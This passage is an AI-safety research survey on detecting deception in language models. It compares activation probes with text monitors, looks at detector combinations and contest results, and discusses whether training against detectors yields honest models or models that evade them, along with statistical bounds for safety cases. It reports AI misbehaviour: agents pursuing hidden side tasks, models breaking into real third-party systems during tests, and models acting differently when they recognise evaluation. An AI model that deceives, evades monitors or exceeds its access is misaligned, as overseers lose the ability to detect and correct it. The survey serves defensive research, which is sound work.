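An obvious pair to combine is a language model that reads the transcript and a probe that reads the activations. The language model can use context from earlier in the conversation, while the probe may detect a lie that the text doesn't reveal. Kumar found that some deception probes respond to a model's deceptive instructions even when its answer is correct. A monitor that checks the answer could help identify these cases.

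Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim tested this pair in *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts* (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, they compared black-box monitors with and without a probe, and tried several ways of aggregating the probe's output. This is the right comparison for a developer who already runs a black-box monitor, since even an accurate probe adds little if it catches only what the monitor already catches. They also confirmed that the probes pick up features that merely tend to accompany deception.

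Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of monitor on a larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of them containing a statement that the model should know is false. They tested the probes on AI agents doing computing tasks, some of which also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that didn't see the agents' reasoning.

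The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With each detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model tested flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. The main experiments compare the probe and the monitor without combining them, but these figures imply a minimum gain from doing so. At least 25% of all side-task steps must be caught by the probe and missed by the monitor. Flagging a step when either detector fires would therefore raise sensitivity by at least 25 percentage points over the monitor alone, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%.

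The same figures don't show what the monitor would add to the probe. If the probe catches every step that the monitor catches, the monitor adds only false alarms. To find out, a developer would have to count the steps that only the monitor flagged.

### EleutherAI's entry in Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a contest called Aletheia's Quest. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams made the data sets, and a statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. Contestants could test their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, each with transcripts from three model families. EleutherAI entered one detector that used only text and another that also used internal signals, so comparing their results shows what those signals contributed.

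The text-only detector was a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, acting as a judge. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's final reply. It then rewrote that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out the hedging and tone. Finally, it decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It did this twice, with the two options in opposite orders, because language models can favour whichever option comes first.

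EleutherAI added two signals. The first was a self-evaluation, in which the suspect model read its own conversation as if auditing someone else's and said whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector measured how strongly the model preferred "no" over "yes", and gave this the same weight as the judge's score. The second was a linear probe, based on the difference in activations between models that lied when instructed to and models that stayed honest under the same instruction. The detector used the probe only if the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

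| Data set and model | AUROC, text only | AUROC, with internal signals | Balanced accuracy, text only | Balanced accuracy, with internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.907 | 0.942 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.965 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.890 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0.850 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.732 | 0.850 |
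| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Mean | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.832 | 0.890 |

Adding internal signals raised EleutherAI's mean AUROC by 0.019. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap between its two entries, which scored about 0.95 with text alone and 0.97 with internal access. Careful prompting of the judge helped EleutherAI almost nine times as much as the internal signals did, raising its score 0.168 above the 0.758 of the organisers' own judge.

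Balanced accuracy rose by 0.058, but this probably overstates how much the extra signals helped, because the text-only detector's thresholds seem to have been poor on parts of Notus. Under the bell-curve model, the best average balanced accuracy possible with the AUROCs in the table is 0.853 without the signals and 0.883 with them, a gain of 0.030. About half of the reported gain could therefore come from better thresholds.

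AUROC fell only on Nemotron's Notus transcripts. This may be chance, since each data set had only 400 transcripts, but a difference between the models is also a likely cause. EleutherAI found that asking a model to judge its own conversation as if it were another model's worked very well for Qwen, but not for Gemma or Nemotron. The Notus results fit this, with AUROC rising by 0.060 for Qwen and 0.012 for Gemma and falling by 0.018 for Nemotron.

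Averaging a useful second score with a better one, with equal weights, can easily do worse than using the better score alone. On the bell-curve model, if two scores have separations d₁ and d₂ and equal, independent noise, their average has a separation of (d₁ + d₂)/√2. This exceeds d₁ only if d₂ is more than 0.41 times d₁. Nemotron's self-evaluation would therefore have needed an AUROC above 0.72 for the average to improve on the judge's 0.923, or above 0.81 if the noise in the two scores had a correlation of 0.3.

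Probes are riskier to average in, because they can rank answers the wrong way round. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested after the contest did this on at least one unfamiliar data set. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.30 on a new kind of lie were averaged with a judge that scores 0.86, the combined AUROC would be about 0.65. This explains why EleutherAI used its probe only where the judge had nothing to check. The restriction limits the harm, but the published results don't separate the probe's contribution from the self-evaluation's, so the probe may have contributed almost nothing.

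### Whether the judge and the suspect share their errors

EleutherAI didn't report how often the judge and the internal signals missed the same lies, but one of its experiments bears on the question. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie only for the questions the model always answered correctly, and nothing in its wording shows which those are.

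Three judges nevertheless reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, seemingly by using their own knowledge. The small Qwen judge's ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, and among questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the judges did no better than chance. Models learn from much the same text, and in this test, when one model didn't know an answer, the other didn't either about 96% of the time, although each lacked only about 23% of the answers overall.

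A self-evaluation should help most when the suspect has information that the judge lacks, because the suspect can then recognise a false answer that the judge would miss. Such cases are rare on trivia, so the two signals have little room to complement each other. They would be more common with a suspect that has much more knowledge than its judge, or one that lies about itself instead of the world. EleutherAI suspects that the contest's lies were unusually favourable to a judge because it rarely lacked the relevant information, and doubts that a judge weaker than the suspect would do as well on claims that nobody can fact-check.

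### Results on hidden data

The validation scores are also somewhat inflated because contestants could submit a new detector every half hour and keep whichever scored best. The two EleutherAI researchers evaluated around 290 detector variants, partly on a large collection of other data sets they had assembled to guard against this.

The organisers based the final ranking on ten hidden data sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the track with internal access scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, the same signal to which EleutherAI gave half the weight. The win is some evidence that self-evaluation carries over to new lies. It is weaker evidence for combining detectors, because the contest ranked whole systems and the winner's rank doesn't show what each part contributed.

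### One better probe, or the right probe for each lie

Natarajan and colleagues made sixteen specialised probes by changing the training instructions of the Goldowsky-Dill probe so that each targeted one type of deception. They tested the probes on ten data sets of answers by Gemma 2 9B to see how much a developer could gain from them.

The original probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best alternative, chosen using 150 labelled answers, reached 0.721. That gain of 0.032 came from a better choice of training instructions, not from combining probes. Choosing the best specialised probe for each data set gave a mean of 0.797.

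The higher figure is biased upward, because they chose each probe by its score on the same answers they used to calculate the reported figure. Among sixteen probes, some will do well on a particular sample by luck. Their smallest data set had 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. By a rough calculation, if all sixteen probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on that data set and their sampling errors had a correlation of 0.7, the best of them would score about 0.77.

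Luck doesn't explain all of the gain. When Natarajan and his co-authors picked the best probe on half of a data set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated 16 new data sets, one for each type of deception. The probe for the matching type ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the original probe on 12. So knowing the type of deception in advance helps, although less reliably than the 0.797 suggests.

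A second difficulty is that a developer usually doesn't know the type of deception, and has to choose a probe before knowing whether the answer is deceptive at all. The developer could run all sixteen probes and flag an answer if any of them fires, but if each falsely flags 1% of honest answers, together they could falsely flag up to 16%.

A large part of the improvement on one data set, where the model is under pressure to lie about well-known facts, came from avoiding a bad probe. The original probe scored 0.374, below chance, and the best specialised one scored 0.697. Reversing the original probe's verdicts would have given 0.626. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a customer who asks whether the company knew about a software fault. The original probe flags this answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied, but a probe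 trained on overt lies does not.

The two probes make different errors here, so combining them could help. But Natarajan and colleagues never combined the probes' scores, and the correlations they reported don't show how often two probes missed the same lie. They recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. That is good advice for a developer worried about one specific kind, such as an agent hiding its capabilities, but it helps less with a system that can choose which kind to use.

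### Combinations that did not help

An earlier EleutherAI project on anomaly detection shows how two detectors can fail in different cases and still do no better combined than one alone. The researchers trained Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question mentioned one group of names, called Alice-like, and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned another, called Bob-like. A detector learned what normal activity looks like from easy Alice-like questions alone, then had to detect Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names.

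The detector used the network's activations and attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if a component's activity were replaced with its average. For each kind of information, it measured how far a new example lay from the normal ones, allowing for how much normal examples vary. It then combined the two kinds, either by merging their features before measuring the distance or by averaging the two separate distances.

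| Data set | Activations | Attribution | Merged features | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all data sets | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |

On average, both combinations had a lower AUROC than activations alone. Yet activations did badly on inference between sentences, where attribution did well, and attribution did badly on hemispheres, where activations were almost perfect. Using the better of the two on each of the last four data sets would give a mean AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for activations alone. In each combination, one source seems to have dominated the other. The merged features fail where activations fail, and the averaged scores mostly stay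 close to attribution.

A better rule for combining might have captured some of that benefit, but the detector had no examples of Bob-like behaviour to learn one from. A developer looking for an unknown kind of deception has the same problem. As in the contest, improving one detector helped more than combining several. Scoring activations by comparing the normal examples with the whole unlabelled test set raised the mean AUROC to 0.936. The project reported accuracy for each data set but not how often the detectors were wrong on the same questions.

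Al Zami and colleagues combined two signals designed to be different. The first, a persona direction, is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The second, a knowledge direction, is the difference in activations between questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same denial of knowledge as the model's reply, so the difference in activations couldn't come from the reply's wording.

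The knowledge direction worked in some cases where the persona direction failed. In the Liars' Bench setting where a model denies knowing a hazardous answer, some lies and honest denials are worded identically. In this setting, the persona directions did no better than random directions on Llama or Qwen, because they mainly tracked the wording of a reply. The knowledge direction distinguished identically worded true and false denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

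Adding the two scores nevertheless had mixed results. On Llama, the sum was no better on average than the persona direction alone, and it caught fewer lies at strict thresholds. Adding the knowledge direction improved performance across data sets on two of the other three models and reduced it on the third. On the contest's hidden data, the sum would have placed 16th of 30.

Part of the reason may be that a signal about one kind of lie is mostly noise for the others. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 for one kind of lie, adding an equally weighted score that is uninformative about that lie lowers the AUROC to 0.82. A developer would want to add the knowledge score only when a model denies knowing something, which can be seen from the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues' comparison by kind of lie can help find such rules, although it doesn't count how often detectors miss the same lies.

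Giving the results to a more flexible user, such as an AI agent that audits other models, may not solve the problem either. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which white-box tools did not improve such an agent's performance.

### Several readings of one network

A developer with a single network can also combine probes from different layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in two ways, using six layers spread across most of the network's depth. For the simpler detectors, they trained a separate probe on each layer and averaged the results, leaving out layers that fit the training data badly. The more complex detectors take all six layers as input together and can learn how the layers relate.

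In one of the tests for hidden side tasks, the methods mostly had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on the larger models. On Kimi K3, the detectors that read layers jointly reached 0.98, while the averaged linear probes reached 0.89. The joint detectors also did better when a hint had led a model to change an answer it otherwise gave consistently. However, they read the whole of the last exchange, while the averaged probes read only one token, so their advantage could come from the extra tokens rather than from combining layers.

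The same researchers also use a subtraction similar to the earlier one that removed shared noise from a lie score. After the model replies, they insert a question, such as whether it responded truthfully. They score the conversation once with "yes" as the model's answer and once with "no", and take the difference. This cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as a tense subject. In tests of models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, the subtraction improved every probe on the larger Qwen models.

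### The missing test of lies and human models

None of these experiments uses a human-model detector. The anomaly-detection project comes close in one respect, because some of its questions ask what a named character thinks. On those questions, a model that switches from Alice to Bob switches from the truth to a particular person's mistaken belief, much as the human simulator does. But the project uses both of its sources of information to detect the same switch, and the Bob-like answers are not lies if the question really is about what Bob thinks.

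The models with a secret belief about the user's gender are closer to what a test of combined detectors requires. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated these models' false denials from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83, much better than the earlier probes that Cooney and colleagues tested. Al Zami and colleagues tried their knowledge direction on similar models from Liars' Bench, where it did slightly better than random directions on Llama and failed on Mistral. Neither Hollinsworth's group nor Al Zami's also read the model's representation of the user's gender from the same activations, as Chen and colleagues did for an ordinary chatbot.

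With such a reading, a developer could compare what the model represents with what it claims. If its activations represent the user as a woman but it says it has no information about the user's gender, the claim looks false. This comparison would use the content of the human model instead of adding two suspicion scores. It would also raise a new kind of false alarm, because ordinary chatbots represent their users' gender too, and a chatbot that denies having such information may have no access to that representation.

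Existing benchmarks would also be a poor test of a lie detector paired with a human-model detector. The human-model detector could help the lie detector ignore false statements that the user isn't meant to believe. The pair should do best on these statements, but the benchmarks' labels count them as lies. For example, EleutherAI quotes an answer that begins by saying it will be deceptive and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This is a lie under the contest's definition, so the pair would lose points for not flagging it.

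A lie detector paired with a human-model detector should also catch misleading true statements, but Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude these from their probes' targets. Under their labels, flagging an estate agent's true but misleading answers about a roof would be a false alarm. A human-model detector could therefore work perfectly and still appear to make the lie detector worse. EleutherAI expects deception in long tasks to consist increasingly of omissions and distorted reports, without any single clearly false claim. Detecting this probably requires knowing what the model expects its reader to conclude, so a test of the pair would need transcripts labelled for strategic deception instead of false statements.

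## Selecting or training systems with the detectors

Even if researchers built such a test and measured both detectors accurately, the value of a clean result would depend on how the developer uses the detectors. A developer can check a finished model once, discard failing models and train new ones until one passes, or train a model on the detectors' scores so that it learns to get clean results. The error rates were measured on models that had no chance to adapt to the detectors, so they may not apply to a model trained on the scores.

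Suppose the rates in the worked example apply to whole models, so that 5% of the models a developer might train are deceptive. Both tests together pass 2% of deceptive models and 57% of honest ones, so a model that passes a single check has a 0.18% chance of being deceptive. A failure is much weaker evidence. About 46% of all models fail, and 89% of those are honest, mostly because the human-model detector gives so many false alarms. A developer whose model has failed therefore has good reason to try again.

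### Rejecting models that fail

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) argues that retrying until a model passes a test is different from training on the test. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

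If the developer picks ideas at random and throws away every model that fails, Bayes' rule applies. The odds of alignment start at 10 to 90, a pass multiplies them by 9, and the accepted model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects a chance of about 10%, the same as without any test. He assumes that a misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from one that passes, so training would make that change without removing the misalignment. He concedes that the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves, not a mathematical result.

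In his illustration, two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who succeeds does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but passing it is evidence of speaking French only in Alice's case.

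In the worked example, each new model has a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% chance of being deceptive and passing, and a 0.95 × 0.57 = 54% chance of being honest and passing. If each model is an independent draw, earlier failures change neither figure, so the accepted model has a 0.18% chance of being deceptive however many the developer rejected before it. On average the developer has to train 1.8 models. Now suppose that training on both scores raises a deceptive model's chance of passing from 2% to 50%, while honest models still pass 57% of the time. A model that passes then has a

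0.05 × 0.50 / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.57) = 4.4%

chance of being deceptive, which is close to the 5% the developer started with.

Rejecting models that fail a weak test does little good if very few models are aligned to begin with. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

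The argument's weakest assumption is that each attempt is an independent draw. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this very unrealistic. Successive training runs may differ only in a few settings, and even quite different ideas come from the same research community, with the same gaps in its understanding. Each failure should therefore lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

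As an extreme case, suppose the developer has a single recipe, which produces either only honest models or, with 5% probability, only deceptive ones. A rejection is 0.98/0.43 ≈ 2.3 times as probable if the recipe produces deceptive models as it is if the recipe produces honest ones.

| Models rejected before one passes | Chance the accepted model is deceptive, independent draws | Chance the accepted model is deceptive, one recipe |
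|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.18% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.18% | 10% |

After five rejections, a pass leaves the developer more worried than before testing. Real cases presumably lie between the two columns. A developer who makes a substantial change after each failure is closer to the first column, but only if the change affects whether the model deceives.

### What training changes

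MacDermott concludes that using a misalignment detector for training is "doomed". The reply disputes this with the odds form of Bayes' rule, writing T for passing the test:

odds(aligned | T, training) = [P(T | aligned, training) / P(T | misaligned, training)] × odds(aligned | training).

Training on a detector affects both factors on the right. It usually makes the test less informative, which lowers the first, but it may also produce more aligned models, which raises the second. MacDermott's example holds the second factor fixed. According to the reply, training won't necessarily turn misaligned models that fail the test into ones that pass just because the two are close, since the result also depends on what the rest of the training already favours.

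In the worked example, training on both scores raised the share of deceptive models that pass from 2% to 50%, so a pass is 25 times weaker as evidence. To end up as safe as with rejection alone, training would have to cut the odds of deception by the same factor, which means reducing the share of deceptive models from 5% to about 0.2%. That is a large reduction, but whether training on a detector achieves anything like it is an empirical question.

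### Lie detectors in preference learning

The research organisation FAR.AI has studied the question in preference learning, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Reviewers who can't spot a lie may prefer it to the truth, and the model then learns to lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a remedy in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful, more expensive reviewer.

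They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the background facts include a fault that recommended unsuitable content to children. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it while labelling the rest.

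The reviewers were simulated. A truthful answer got a reward of 1, a lie that the probe missed got 2, and a lie that it flagged got −1. The labels then favoured the lie with probability

e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth)),

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the probe catches 60% of lies, the labels favour the truthful answer in 64% of pairs overall. But they still favour the missed lies, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method doesn't remove this incentive.

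The trained model's honesty depended on the detector's sensitivity, the training algorithm, and how far training could move the model from its starting point. The DPO algorithm, which learns from the labelled pairs alone, produced models that deceived in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic sensitivities. The GRPO algorithm has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a second model, trained on the labels, scores highly. GRPO produced honest models when the detector was sensitive enough. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. GRPO also produced honest models at a sensitivity of about 70% if a strong penalty kept the model close to an earlier version of itself.

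Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector with a sensitivity above 90% on relevant data, training with algorithms that explore less, strongly penalising movement away from a trusted model, and adding a monitor that is not used for labelling.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, on five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six smaller Qwen models. They set the detector's sensitivity to values between 60% and 99%, and adjusted the penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. At a sensitivity of 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with size was robust only at sensitivities of 80% or more.

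The detector misses only 1% of lies but leaves 14% of answers deceptive and undetected, probably in part because of the threshold. To compare all the models, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, which is likely stricter than the threshold used in labelling. The 99% detection rate also applies to lies in the original data set, not to those the trained model writes.

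The improvement with size isn't entirely due to the detector either, since larger models deceived less even before reinforcement learning began. In most of the experiments, this initial rate of deception predicted the final result about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. The larger reward models were, if anything, better at learning the careless reviewers' preferences, at least when the detector was less sensitive.

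The method is cheap only if the detector rarely flags honest answers. At a sensitivity of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest answers by Llama models and 1.9% of those by Qwen models. According to FAR.AI's summary of the study, detectors trained on the MASK benchmark flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Half of the answers to be labelled are lies, 90% of which are also flagged, so with these detectors the expensive reviewers would read roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of all Qwen answers. A cheaper variant penalises every flagged answer, honest or not, and produced about as little undetected deception. The advice to developers is to spend first on representative training data for the detector.

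These experiments are a favourable case. Every lie contradicts facts visible in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could also catch it, and every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. The researchers also knew which answers were lies, so they could measure honesty without the probe. A developer who trains on a detector because nothing else reveals the lies cannot check honesty this way. Some trained models, in these experiments and elsewhere, kept misbehaving without being flagged, and *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found the same low monitor score in runs with little misbehaviour and in runs that were almost entirely misbehaviour.

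More direct training can also work. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as the only signal for making Qwen3-14B more honest, with a second penalty to preserve its other abilities. Training on a fixed probe was unreliable, but repeatedly refitting the probes as the model changed made it more honest on MASK. A new probe trained afterwards could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers about as well as a probe trained on the original model. This is evidence against the view that such training must fail. But the new probe was trained on instructed lies, which are the easiest kind to detect, so its success is only weak evidence that probes could still detect subtler deception.

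### Keeping a detector in reserve

The usual response to this uncertainty is to leave some detectors out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that once a model has trained on a detector, developers expect a good score whether or not the model is aligned, so the score is no longer much evidence of alignment. A detector left out of training can still give a result they didn't expect. It also needn't be as robust as one used in training. FAR.AI's deception team points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a method can be useful for evaluation even if it would stop working once models were trained on it.

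Some writers would keep every tool that reads a model's internals out of training. The blogger thezvi calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Bronson Schoen, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations, they may have nothing deeper to check.

Nanda thinks, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that a complete ban on this research would be a mistake. All training rewards some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and internals might capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. Training on a linear probe might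 also leave other interpretability methods intact. He had worried more about probes that developers keep refitting, so the Qwen3 result above is encouraging, though it concerns one model and one kind of lie.

Suppose the developer in the worked example trains on the lie detector and reserves the human-model detector for testing. In the worst case, a clean lie test then gives no evidence about deception. A clean human-model test still lowers the chance of deception from 5% to 0.87%, provided training hasn't affected that detector. That is nearly five times the 0.18% chance that would remain after two clean tests if the developer had trained on neither detector. In this worst case, training on the lie detector leaves a lower chance of deception only if it reduces the share of deceptive models from 5% to below about 1.1%.

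Training on one detector could also weaken the other if both read similar activations. If the human-model detector's miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, a clean result would leave a 2.6% chance of deception. To find a reserve detector whose sensitivity hardly falls, a developer can first train a model organism on one detector and measure how many of its remaining lies the others catch.

False alarms also affect which detector to reserve. Reserving the lie detector would leave a 1.1% chance of deception after a clean result, slightly worse than the 0.87% with the human-model detector. But the lie detector rejects only 5% of honest models, while the human-model detector rejects 40%. The reply to MacDermott mentions training runs that cost $10 billion each. If each failure meant starting again, reserving the human-model detector would waste an average of about $7 billion on discarded models, compared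 with about $1 billion for the lie detector.

A reserved detector can't improve the model. If it is the best one available, the developer trains on worse signals and learns only at the end whether they were enough. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that detecting misalignment lets researchers study how to remove it by iterating, or even training, against their detectors, and that this is more useful with a more robust detector. The detectors that would help most in training are therefore often the ones a developer would most like to reserve.

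A detector can lose its independence even if its score is never part of the training objective. Suppose a model fails the reserved human-model test, and the developer adjusts the training and tests again, up to ten times. If none of the adjustments affects whether the model deceives, and each version of a deceptive model has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of the ten passes is 65%. An honest model is almost certain to pass eventually. After a pass, the chance of deception is then 3.3% instead of 0.87%. Adjusting and retesting by hand has some of the same effect as training on the detector, but more slowly.

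Statisticians have the same problem with data set aside to check their conclusions, because each look at the data can influence the next analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm that gives noisy answers to an analyst's questions about such data and stops once it has used up a fixed budget. Its guarantees concern chance patterns in a sample, so they don't carry over to a model that changes between tests. A budget is still a sensible precaution, and a developer could decide before training how many times to consult the reserved detector, then report that number and the failures alongside any clean result.

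## From detector results to an estimate for a whole system

Even if a developer has kept the detectors out of training and limited how often it uses them, the detectors only classify individual transcripts. To decide whether to release the system, the developer needs a claim about everything the system will do once people use it.

### What finding nothing implies

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 transcripts at random from the assistant's ordinary use, each containing one answer, and flags an answer only if both detectors fire. In the worked example, this rule has a sensitivity of 72%. Reviewers read every flagged answer and confirm no deception. If the system deceives in a share q of its answers, each sampled answer has a chance of 0.72q of being both deceptive and flagged, so the chance of finding nothing is

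(1 − 0.72q)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−2,160q).

This falls to 5% when 2,160q is about 3. At 95% confidence, then,

q ≤ 3 / (3,000 × 0.72) = 0.14%.

In ten million answers, that allows up to some 14,000 deceptive ones.

The rule also includes the reviewers, who have to tell real deception from the false alarms, about 60 in the 3,000 answers. If they recognise only 80% of the deceptive answers they read, the effective sensitivity is 58% and the bound rises to 0.17%.

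Flagging an answer when either detector fires would lower the bound to 0.10%, but reviewers would have to read about 1,290 false alarms. If reviewing takes most of the effort, keeping the stricter rule and sampling 6,000 answers is better, because it gives a bound of 0.07% with about 120 false alarms. The earlier advice for reassurance on a single answer was the opposite, because the either rule's higher sensitivity mattered most there. A larger sample can make up for deception that a rule misses by chance, but not for a kind that it always misses.

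### When the bound fails

The sensitivity is the least reliable input because it was estimated from planted lies. The table shows the bound for 3,000 clean transcripts if the true sensitivity differs from that estimate.

| Sensitivity to the system's own deception | Upper bound on the rate | Deceptive answers in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 72% | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 30% | 0.33% | 33,000 |
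| 5% | 2.0% | 200,000 |
| 0% | None | No limit |

The row for 5% is realistic for some detectors, since the Goldowsky-Dill probe caught only about that share of trained lies.

The sample may also leave out part of the system's use. If a tenth of all use consists of long tasks that the developer didn't sample, the bound for all use is 0.9 × 0.14% + 10%, or about 10%, since all of those tasks could involve deception. This kind of gap occurred in a search for a different problem, when Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real third-party systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting transcripts for the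 evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

Those incidents show that a small sample can easily miss rare events, though they were not necessarily deception. If each of the first three had occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

Similar transcripts provide less evidence than different ones. Suppose the 3,000 transcripts are ten versions of each of 300 scenarios, and the system deceives in either all versions of a scenario or none. The sample then contains only 300 independent cases, and the bound is about 1%. Many automated audits use families of related scenarios, so a large number of transcripts can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

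The last problem is that a system may recognise when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of the company's behavioural audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of this were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

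Suppose the system never deceives in the 43% of tests it recognises, and the other 57% are representative of real use. Then only 1,710 of the 3,000 transcripts provide evidence, and the bound rises from 0.14% to 0.24%. This modest increase assumes that whether the system recognises a test is unrelated to whether the test offers a good opportunity to deceive. If the system recognises exactly the tests that offer one, the remaining transcripts provide no bound. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reported how often the model was aware of being tested but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour. Without that estimate, we can't tell which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

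### From a rate to a probability

A bound on the rate doesn't give the probability that the system is deceptive. Suppose the developer initially puts that probability at 5% and assumes a deceptive system would deceive at a fixed rate. If reviewers never wrongly confirm deception in an honest system, the 3,000 clean transcripts change the 5% as follows.

| Rate at which a deceptive system would deceive | Chance of finding nothing | Chance that the system is deceptive |
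|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 4.9% |

The sample almost rules out a system that deceives often, but it provides hardly any evidence about one that deceives once in 100,000 answers. At that rate, the system would still deceive a hundred times in ten million answers, and a strategic deceiver would choose the occasions that mattered most to it.

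### How a safety case uses detector results

Since clean transcripts alone can't exclude rare deception, developers combine them with other evidence in a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy. The break-ins Anthropic found happened in tests, so a safety case covering only customer use would have missed them.

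For deception, the core of such an argument is usually something like this:

1. Behavioural tests and detectors have found no dangerous deception.
2. The system is not capable enough to hide dangerous deception from them.
3. Therefore, the system is probably not dangerously deceptive.

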